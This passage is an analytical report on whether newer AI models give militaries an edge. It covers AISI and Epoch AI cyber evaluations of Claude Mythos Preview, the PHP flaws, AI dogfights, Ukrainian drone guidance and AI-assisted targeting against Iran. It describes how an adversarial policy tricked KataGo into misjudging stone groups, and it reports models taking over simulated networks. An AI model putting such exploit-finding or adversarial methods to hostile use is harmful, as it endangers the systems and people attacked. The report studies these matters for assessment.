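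METR's tasks are mostly software jobs with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and progress on less tidy work looks weaker. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed. The gap between two releases would shrink if horizons grew more slowly, but not if they merely started lower, because the newer model could still have twice the horizon of the older one. Naam reports that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more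 slowly than forecast.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A better model could change military results soonest in hacking. A state doesn't need a factory to use a new model against a computer network, and it can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the computing power. Hacking also suits the way developers now train AI. The research organization Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A computer can also check whether an attack on a program worked.

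In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their own software first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

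AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares the model with its predecessors. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never took over the network. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and took over the network in 3 of its 10 attempts. The average rose by 38%, but no earlier model had taken over the network at all.

With only ten attempts per model, the difference could be due to chance. If two equally good models had three successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would have all three about 11% of the time. But a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, showed the same pattern. Mythos Preview did not finish it in AISI's first published tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that a stronger version of the model later finished it in 3 of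 10 attempts, while no other model finished it.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can build an exploit, which uses a known flaw to make a program do something its owner does not want. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index shows a real jump, though part of Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 reflects how quickly models from all developers were improving.

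Some all-or-nothing tests show gradual gains rather than a leap from zero. A test from the security company Irregular, included in Epoch AI's collection, counts only attacks that a model completes from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6% of attacks, Mythos Preview 29.2% and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, 36.7%. Mythos 5 is a useful improvement over Mythos Preview, but an attacker using Mythos Preview would already have succeeded in more than a quarter of attempts. The sudden change comes when a model first completes a kind of attack, and later models mostly improve the success rate.

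The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. According to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for moving data that several AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, users found that the model raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves human experts time.

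This difference matters for an attacker with limited staff. If old models already find more flaws than the team can turn into working attacks, the team gains little from a model that finds more flaws and a great deal from one that is better at building exploits. A defender gains more from better flaw-finding, because it can fix a flaw without building an attack, though an exploit helps to prove that the flaw is real.

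Observers disagreed about whether Mythos Preview broke the trend. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that its overall ability was about what one should expect given its size and the time since earlier models, but that its hacking ability had crossed a dangerous threshold. His view is compatible with Epoch AI's, since general ability can stay near its trend while one skill improves faster. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought that officials had reacted more strongly than the evidence about its use in the field justified.

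How long the lead lasted is also uncertain. Five weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized OpenAI model, was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI cautions that some comparisons with the standard GPT-5.5 used the weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, and that others relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which can hide a difference in ability.

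### The PHP flaws

Security researchers have used some of these abilities outside the laboratory, on PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), they found two critical flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, 2026. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to build exploits before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

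By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Defenders had found the flaws first and had a fix ready that every website owner could copy for free. By contrast, nobody repaired the simulated companies' networks in AISI's exercises while the model was attacking.

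The case is evidence against the idea that AI hacking leads straight to collapse, but it doesn't test the effect of a generation gap, because attackers and defenders could buy similar models and neither side was known to be a generation ahead. Five days without reports of mass attacks is also weak evidence against quiet ones. A government that found such flaws would probably keep them secret and save them for the opening hours of a war. Even a defender who could repair everything in a week might lose power, communications or radar coverage before the repairs were finished. An early lead in AI could help either side. Defenders with the newest model can fix flaws before anyone else finds them, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing.

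### Simulated and real dogfights

Air combat is one of the few military tasks in which AI has fought skilled humans under controlled conditions. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered AI pilots to fly simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Banger flew in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset.

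The rules favored the AI. The simulation gave it its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft has to estimate from imperfect sensors, while Banger had to search through a headset. They fought one-on-one at close range with only guns. The AI also made head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. A collision does no harm in a simulator, but a pilotless aircraft might accept that risk in war, so the advantage from these attacks was only partly unfair.

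Five fights are also too few to show whether the AI's advantage was small or overwhelming. If the AI and Banger had been equally good, the AI would have won all five about 3% of the time, so the score is good evidence that the AI was better under those rules. But an AI with only a 55% chance of winning each fight would still have won all five about 5% of the time.

DARPA next moved AI pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. In December 2022, the AI pilots flew it against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, the officer who ran the program, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. By September 2023, the X-62A was flying practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights, and the safety pilots never had to take over during a dogfight.

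DARPA did not announce who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024 and described its contest with a very experienced pilot as roughly even. He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced one. This time the AI had to obey safety rules and cope with real air and sensors. The public record therefore shows that AI can fly a fighter competently at close range, but not that it repeated its 2020 shutout in the air.

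Modern fighter pilots usually try to win with radar and missiles before they can see each other. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI pilot from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in practice fights at this range, including one against a real Gripen with a human pilot. Sensors and timing matter more than aim at this range, so a better AI pilot could gain from detecting and shooting first, as in the simple combat models. The published results of these flight tests don't include a loss-exchange ratio between an AI pilot and its predecessor, which would measure the gap between generations.

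### Opponents who fight back

AISI's exercises had no human defenders, and setting off an alarm did not count against a model. When failed attempts have no consequences, an older model can match a newer one's chance of taking over a network by trying more times, though this is slower and more expensive. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. One that succeeds in 3% of attempts needs about 117 attempts to reach the same chance.

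If defenders notice half of all failed attempts and permanently lock the attacker out when they do, the newer model's overall chance of success falls to 46% and the older model's falls to 6%. Such defenses make both models less dangerous, but they change the newer model's advantage from a lower cost to a higher chance of success. They could instead narrow the gap if the newer model's advantage came from methods that defenders easily detect. AISI says it doesn't know whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and it plans to run exercises with active monitoring and real-time responses.

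Live opponents also look for weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an AI solely to defeat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Their AI won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it. It tricked KataGo into misjudging whether large groups of stones were safe. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program without a computer's help during play.

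KataGo would have far outranked Pelrine on any rating based on normal games. The attackers needed a great many practice games against KataGo to find its weakness, but an enemy in war may get few chances to study a new model before it is used. That favors a side that keeps its newest AI secret and replaces it often. But an older model can beat a newer one if its operators have had time to find a mistake the newer one repeats.

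## AI in current wars: Ukraine and Iran

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, each side studies the other's weapons and keeps changing its own. Many of the attacking drones are nearly identical except that some carry a small AI module, so this war provides the closest comparison yet of two generations in combat. The United States reportedly used far more capable AI in its 2026 campaign against Iran. But it also had stealth aircraft and a much stronger air force than Iran, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate.

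### Terminal guidance and jamming

Many of the attack drones on the Ukrainian front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters loaded with explosives. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles and steers over a radio link. A jammer can break that link by broadcasting strong noise on the same frequencies, and hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends toward its target. Even a working link can have a delay of two or three seconds, during which a truck moving at 60 kilometers per hour travels up to 50 meters.

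Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target without a human pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explains how it works in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera and a small computer that costs $50 to $100. A human still chooses the target. The pilot flies the drone toward it, finds it on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target while another flies the drone, which no longer needs the radio link.

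Whether a drone can get past a jammer depends heavily on how far away its software can lock on to the target. Portable Russian jammers protect valuable vehicles out to roughly 200 to 300 meters. Against a jammer that reaches 300 meters, extending the lock-on range from 200 to 250 meters gains little, because the pilot still loses the drone before it can lock on. Extending it to 350 meters lets the drone lock on outside the jammed area and fly through it without the pilot. Bondar reports that the range at which drones recognize targets grew from 300 meters to an average of about a kilometer in combat. Gradual engineering improvements therefore produced an abrupt gain once drones could lock on from beyond the jammers' reach.

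Wider Russian jamming raised the threshold of autonomy that Ukrainian drones needed. In 2024 a Ukrainian manufacturer complained that Russian forces were jamming along the front line and not just near their vehicles, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Pilots then struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch, long before they could find a target. Some Ukrainian drones now have a form of cruise control that holds their height, speed and direction through a jammed zone, so the pilot can look for a target on the other side.

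### What a higher hit rate is worth

Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation, mainly over the last stretch of flight, raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate rests on interviews in which people from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed with the figures, not on a controlled trial that sent drones with and without autonomous navigation against the same targets under the same jamming. Some of the companies sell these systems, and units may have given the new drones to their best crews or saved them for large, easy targets. The estimate also counted any strike within a "reasonable radius" as a hit, and such a strike might disable a tank without destroying it.

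The gain depends on the pilot's skill. According to the same report, highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without AI. Kirichenko (2025) takes that range as the baseline and puts the success rate with AI at around 80%. The module might therefore make an average pilot five times as effective but a highly skilled one only about twice as effective. It also shortens training, since soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less.

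If each drone has the same independent chance p of hitting, then:

chance of at least one hit with n drones = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Hit rate | Average number of drones per hit | Drones needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (average pilot) | 6.7 | 19 |
| 40% (skilled pilot) | 2.5 | 6 |
| 75% (terminal guidance) | 1.3 | 3 |

Bondar reports that units often need only one or two of the new drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are close to the averages in the table. In a small fight, a crew that sends six drones at six approaching vehicles would hit about one at a 15% hit rate and four or five at 75%.

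Real failures are often not independent. A strong jammer can defeat all 19 older drones, and then sending more doesn't help. Terminal guidance removes much of that shared weakness but can introduce another, because a decoy that works on one copy of the software will probably work on the others.

The effect on a whole army depends on how many of its drones have the module. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, out of nearly 2 million. If those hit 75% of the time and the rest 15%, the average hit rate would have risen only to 15.3%. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports that the true number of AI-enhanced drones may have been much higher, and that Bondar thought the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. At half, the average would reach 45%, triple the old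 rate. The article predicts "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", but at these hit rates an all-AI fleet of the same size would score only five times as many hits.

### From trials to mass use

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian developer who had tested them for almost two years called the technology "raw". It worked reasonably well on long-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters often failed to get within range, lost moving targets and could not recognize anything at 500 meters. Russia had similar trouble with its Lancet drone. In footage from January 2024, one locked onto an armored vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

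This account is much more pessimistic than Bondar's, which she published only three months earlier. Both could be accurate if a few systems worked well while most units had poor ones or none. Bondar herself wrote that the technology was at an early stage.

The military journalist David Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukraine began using AI guidance on FPV drones at large scale in 2025. In the spring of 2026, it did the same with fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front. One of these is the American-made Hornet. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of their strikes relied on AI guidance, according to a defense source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

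Navigation has also improved. In early 2025 Ukraine's best-known long-range drone, the Lyutyi, still needed a human for most of its final approach. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defense ministry describes drones that navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, then switch to autonomous control near the target.

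Drones are also hitting far more targets. Verified strikes rose from about 105,800 in January 2026 to about 200,200 in June, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). The monthly average for the first half of 2026 was about 152,000, compared with about 68,000 in 2025, based on the annual total in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*.

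These figures fit the view that AI guidance made a large difference, but they can't confirm it. They count hits, not launches, so twice as many hits could come from twice as many drones with the same hit rate. January weather is also worse for flying than June weather. Units earn points for each verified strike and can exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to film and report every strike. The ministry does not say what share of the strikes used AI. The best public estimates of the hit rate still come from interviews in 2025.

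### Cable instead of AI

Both armies found a simpler answer to jamming in fiber-optic drones, which receive commands through a thin cable that unrolls behind them, so radio jammers cannot affect them. At the event recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bondar said that the main function of AI on these drones was to overcome jamming, and that developers turned to cable because AI was hard. The cable also carries a better picture than radio, but its weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry, and Ukrainian manufacturers put the maximum range at 40 to 50 kilometers.

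Russia began using fiber-optic drones effectively in mid-2024, and Ukraine was still racing to match Russia's production of them in June 2025. Russia's advantage therefore lasted about a year, and AI did not cause it. AI's benefit is also smaller when measured against fiber-optic drones, the best alternative, than against jammed radio drones. If a fiber-optic drone hits half the time, for example, a drone with AI terminal guidance that hits 75% of the time is 1.5 times as effective, compared with five times as effective as a jammed radio drone that hits 15% of the time.

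AI guidance may matter more on middle-strike drones than on FPVs, because cable cannot replace it 150 kilometers behind the front. Ukrainskyi Tyzhden's *Як українські дрони душать логістику Росії та що це означає для фронту* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 confirmed strikes in a year gradually changed how Russia supplies its troops. In June, a Russian artillery commander said his side had found ways to counter the Hornet drone, according to the state outlet RT's *ВС России нашли способы противодействия американским дронам «Хорнет»* (2026). But in September, Kryzhanivska still considered middle-strike drones effective on some of the most intense parts of the front (*Drone warfare in Ukraine*, 2026). AI and rising production helped create this advantage, which had by then lasted at least four or five months.

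### Jet-powered drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities and power plants with Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design that it builds under the name Geran. Ukraine developed small interceptor drones to shoot down the standard, propeller-driven version and greatly increased their use in early 2026. By May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), and Russian attacks then declined.

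Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The older Geran-3 flies at about 300 kilometers per hour and the newest, the Geran-5, at up to 600, according to h.ua's *Україна збиває лише близько 60% реактивних «Герань»* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said that Ukraine stopped 90–95% of other drones but only about 60% of jet-powered ones.

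Speed creates a sharp threshold because an interceptor cannot catch a faster drone from behind. Suppose an interceptor flies at 350 kilometers per hour. If it starts one kilometer behind a drone flying at 300, it catches up in 72 seconds, but if the drone flies at 400, it never does. The interceptor can still attack a faster drone head-on, but if the drone is flying at 600, they close the last kilometer in less than four seconds, which leaves a human pilot almost no time to correct a mistake. Terminal guidance should help the defender most in this situation. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reports Ukraine's December announcement that an AI-guided interceptor had brought down a Geran-5 head-on, though one success is little evidence of how often this works.

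Ukraine's results against the jets improved unevenly during the autumn:

| Published in 2026 | Share of jet drones stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | About 60% | h.ua |
| September 27 | 55% | Zoria |
| October 1 | 84% in a single raid | NV |
| October 27 | Nearly 60% of Geran-4s, up to 80% in some attacks | Murdoch |
| November 30 | 77% over a week | Vivdych |

The 55% figure comes from *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). The later figures come from *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (NV, 2026), *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch, 2026), and *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). These are official Ukrainian figures and are not strictly comparable, because some include drones that Ukraine jammed and others count only those it shot down.

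At an interception rate of 55%, 45 of every 100 jet drones get through, compared with 5 to 10 of every 100 slower drones at the rates Ukraine achieves against those. By late November Ukraine's defense had improved, but 23% of jet drones still got through, compared with 9% of the others. More jet drones were probably getting through each week than in July, because Russia was launching many more. In the last week of November, 255 were not shot down, which at a 77% interception rate implies that Russia launched about 1,100. Russia launched 1,500 in all of July, and if Ukraine had stopped only 55% of them, about 675 would have got through, or roughly 150 a week.

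The advantage had therefore lasted about five months and was continuing. It came from jet engines rather than AI. H.ua mentions that newer Shaheds carry thermal cameras and some AI functions, but these cannot explain why the fast ones are so much harder to stop. Finding a countermeasure also took less time than producing it in quantity. In September, a Ukrainian military spokesperson said that new interceptors had tested well but that Ukraine still had to build enough of them (Mukhina, 2026, *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale*).

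Larger attacks did not always get a higher share of drones through. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* covers the period before the jets arrived in large numbers. On some days with 100 to 200 drones, 40–50% of them hit, but in some of the largest raids only about 5% did. In the salvo model, the opposite happens because a bigger attack overloads the defenses. Decoys do not explain the difference, because the hit rate for armed drones alone also fell, from 70–80% to 8%. A more likely reason is that some of these raids flew deep into Ukraine and had to pass more defenses.

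### More accurate guided bombs

Russian aircraft drop old bombs fitted with wings and satellite navigation. Ukrainian jamming used to make some of them miss by up to a kilometer, according to CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*. In 2026 the bombs became noticeably more accurate. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes how journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua measured the change by counting craters in satellite images.

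The analysis assumes that Russian pilots rarely aim at empty fields. In an image from June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside fields, 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected from random bombing. On another part of the front, from May to July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5.

The two areas are not fully comparable. In the 2025 area, even perfect bombing could not have produced a ratio above 3.2, because 704 is 3.2 times 218. The 2026 area must have had a smaller share of land outside fields, so some of the increase could come from the difference in landscape. The researchers also did not know what the pilots were aiming at.

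Russian bombs have reportedly become harder to jam because of better antennas, not AI. A jam-resistant antenna combines signals from several elements to cancel noise from a jammer's direction. In theory, an antenna with n elements can cancel up to n − 1 jammers. Russia moved from four elements to eight by March 2024, to twelve by April 2025 and then to sixteen. A defender with ten jammers covering a target could in principle defeat a bomb with an eight-element antenna but not one with a twelve-element antenna, so a series of modest upgrades may have crossed a threshold.

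The improvement became noticeable around the end of 2025. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, perhaps because Ukraine was adapting its jamming, but it stayed well above the 2025 level, so the advantage lasted at least half a year. Russia dropped fewer bombs in the autumn, so the better accuracy did not necessarily mean more damage.

### Why better drones have not broken the stalemate

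CSIS describes the battlefield in Ukraine as "drawn to a stalemate", and the two armies were still fighting in December 2026. Drones that hit their targets several times as often have not broken the stalemate, partly because both sides have them. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets, of which Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in May 2025. Bondar has since concluded that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat (*Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, The AI Policy Podcast).

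When both sides get better drones, the defender benefits more. Drones can destroy a position, but soldiers still have to cross open ground to occupy it, where they are easier to find than defenders in a covered trench. Suppose older drones hit 30 of every 100 attackers and 5 of every 100 defenders, and better guidance doubles both numbers. The attackers now lose 60 and the defenders 10, so the attack is more likely to fail even though neither side has gained a technological lead.

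Armies also offer fewer good targets once drones become dangerous. CSIS reports that Russia has used donkeys and horses to carry supplies because drones had become so good at finding vehicles. Suppose 100 drones with a 15% hit rate each attack a different truckload of supplies and destroy 15 of 100 truckloads. If the hit rate rises to 75%, the army can divide the same supplies into 500 small loads. The 100 drones then destroy 75 loads, which is still 15% of the supplies. The attacker still gains something because moving supplies in small loads is slow and tiring, but the gain is far smaller than the fivefold increase in hit rate.

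Heavy losses move the front only if the army suffering them cannot replace them in time. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts about 193,500 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones between January and mid-July 2026, or roughly 30,000 a month. Even if this count by one of the warring parties is accurate, a country that recruits as many soldiers as it loses can continue the war, though with less experienced troops.

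Axe thinks the strikes on supply routes might still prove decisive. Suppose, for example, that part of the front needs 100 truckloads a day and the Russians can send 140. If drones destroy 20% of the trucks, 112 loads arrive, which is still enough. If they destroy 40%, only 84 arrive and the troops begin to run short. The campaign could therefore look ineffective for months and then succeed quickly. The outcome would depend on how much spare capacity Russia has and how fast it can protect its roads.

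Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, estimates that technology in Ukraine has a learning cycle of six weeks. The larger advantages lasted from several months to about a year, because the other side had to invent a countermeasure and also produce it in large numbers. That is long enough to kill many people and destroy a lot of equipment, but so far the advantages have been too brief or too small for either army to win the war with them.

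### Operation Epic Fury

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was much more one-sided than the war in Ukraine. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and oversaw the operation against Iran, said that AI tools helped people sift through large amounts of data and could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). He said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He did not name the tools.

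Press reports identified the AI tools as the Maven Smart System, a military data platform built by Palantir, and Anthropic's Claude model, which ran inside it. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites the Washington Post's unnamed sources, who said that the combination suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. They also credited it with turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, says that Maven lets users ask questions about operational data in ordinary language. The center considered it "highly likely" that analysts used Claude to find patterns and provide guidance, but inferred this from how the software fits together. The evidence for the general use of AI is strong, but the details of Claude's role depend mainly on anonymous sources.

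U.S. Central Command published running totals of the targets it struck, including in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026). The ten-day total comes from Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*.

| Period | Total targets by the end | Average per day in the period |
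|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Days 2–10 | More than 5,000 | About 440 |
| Days 11–13 | About 6,000 | About 330 |
| Days 14–29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |

The first-day figure may include Israeli strikes, which would exaggerate the drop that followed. Still, the pace was highest on the first day, when fast targeting probably mattered least because planners can prepare opening strikes long in advance. It then settled at a little over 300 targets a day. Over the 29 days, American forces flew more than 11,000 combat flights, about one for each target. If aircraft and weapons limited the pace, software that produced twice as many targets would not have doubled the number of strikes, although it might have helped commanders choose better targets.

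Speed should matter most against targets that move. Suppose a missile launcher leaves its position after 40 minutes and an aircraft needs 20 minutes to reach it. The staff then has 20 minutes to identify the launcher and approve the strike. Cutting the staff's work from two hours to 30 minutes would still be too slow, cutting it to 15 minutes would catch the launcher, and cutting it to 15 seconds would add no benefit. A bunker, by contrast, will still be there the next day. An estimate of AI's effect would therefore need separate figures for moving and fixed targets, which a total of 11,000 does not provide.

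### The risk of mistaken targets

Public accounts of AI in the Iran campaign cover speed much more than mistakes. Israel's war in Gaza provides better evidence about the risk of mistakes. CSIS reports that Israeli officers used to identify about 50 targets a year by hand, while an AI system called Gospel could suggest more than 100 a day. One analyst admitted to spending 20 seconds on each target and contributing nothing except approval. Officers also said that facial recognition software sometimes wrongly linked people to Hamas.

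These systems' errors show why Cooper's assurance about human decisions is incomplete, but they can't be used to estimate how often the tools in Iran were wrong, because the systems and the rules for using them were different. One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,000 targets in less than six hours, while spending half an hour on each would take more than 60 people a full eight-hour day. Faster targeting also produces more errors unless accuracy improves. If 2% of suggested targets were wrong and nobody caught them, a campaign with 1,000 targets would include 20 mistaken strikes and one with 11,000 would include 220.

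### How much of the result came from AI

The campaign did great damage in its first weeks. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on March 10 that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90% since the operation began. By the end of March, American forces had damaged or destroyed more than 150 Iranian vessels. At least seven American service members had died and about 140 had been wounded by mid-March.

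It did not stop Iran from shooting back in those first ten days, and the death of Iran's leader did not end the war. Around the twelfth day, President Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target". In the next two and a half weeks, American forces struck about as many targets as they had before.

Several things other than AI could have produced these results. The American force included B-2 bombers and F-22 and F-35 fighters, which are hard to detect on radar, and aircraft that jam radar. Central Command called it the largest concentration of American firepower in the region in a generation. The Americans also attacked Iran's air defenses, and each one they destroyed made later flights safer. Finding Khamenei required intelligence about where he would be, which someone had to collect before software could sort it. The fall in missile attacks could reflect destroyed launchers,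 but also dead commanders, broken communications or an Iranian decision to save missiles.

A superior air force helped the Coalition win a lopsided victory in 1991 without modern AI. In Iran, AI would have achieved very little without aircraft that could reach their targets. AI's effect may still have been large, because a tool that is useless alone can multiply the value of an air force. If Central Command hit twice as many mobile launchers with AI as it would have without it, AI could have saved many American lives, even though the United States would have dominated the war anyway.

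Central Command may have the records to settle this. It could compare the time from detection to strike in 2026 with the time in earlier campaigns, or compare units that relied heavily on Maven with units that used it less against similar targets. Comparing two versions of Claude on the same intelligence would measure the gap between generations directly. The published totals cannot isolate the effect of an AI gap, because Iran also trailed the United States in aircraft, sensors and weapons.

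## Turning a better model into a better force, and how fast rivals copy it

Press reports say American analysts used Claude against Iran. If they did, it was possible only because Palantir had already connected the model to military data and officials had approved it for classified networks. An armed force has to do similar work for every new model. Meanwhile, its rivals can adopt their own models or copy the leader's. A lead of several months on published tests can therefore grow or shrink greatly, or disappear, by the time the models reach combat.

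### From release to combat

| Step | What has to happen | Can a software update do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Security officials approve the model for a particular network and level of secrecy | No, though later versions of an approved model should need less checking |
| Integration | Engineers connect the model to data, sensors and other programs | Yes, if the old and new models use the same connections |
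| Testing | Testers look for dangerous errors under realistic conditions | Partly, because simulations are quick but field trials are not |
| Training | Users learn what the model does well and when to distrust it | No |
| Doctrine and organization | Commanders change how units fight and who makes which decisions | No |
| Production | Factories build the drones, sensors and munitions that the software needs | No |

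A drone that already has a camera and a spare computer needs only the first three steps to get better tracking software, but a brigade that wants to replace half its tanks with drones needs all six, and the last two may take years.

How often a force updates matters as much as how fast it installs a model the first time. If developers release better models continuously, then:

average age of the software in use = installation delay + half the time between updates

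A force that installs models one month after release but updates only once a year uses software that is seven months old on average. Updating every three months would cut the average to two and a half months.

Skipping tests saves time, but a flaw that goes unnoticed will be in every copy of the program. A trial with 20 drones has an 88% chance of revealing a flaw that makes 10% of drones crash, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that makes 1% crash. A short trial can catch a disastrous update but will often miss a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions, and an enemy may learn to create those conditions.

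### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to shorten these steps. In a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, he ordered its AI office to put the latest models into use within 30 days of public release. He also told program managers to insist on modular designs, in which standard connections let another company replace a component without the original contractor's help. A new board could waive any requirement that the law does not impose. Hegseth listed testing, certification and security approvals among possible "blockers", and wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended.

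The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a portal through which soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. A senior official said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them almost every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Only about 80,000 had been using generative AI when the administration took office in January 2025. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure a day later, so officials may be counting users in different ways, but both figures are more than half the workforce.

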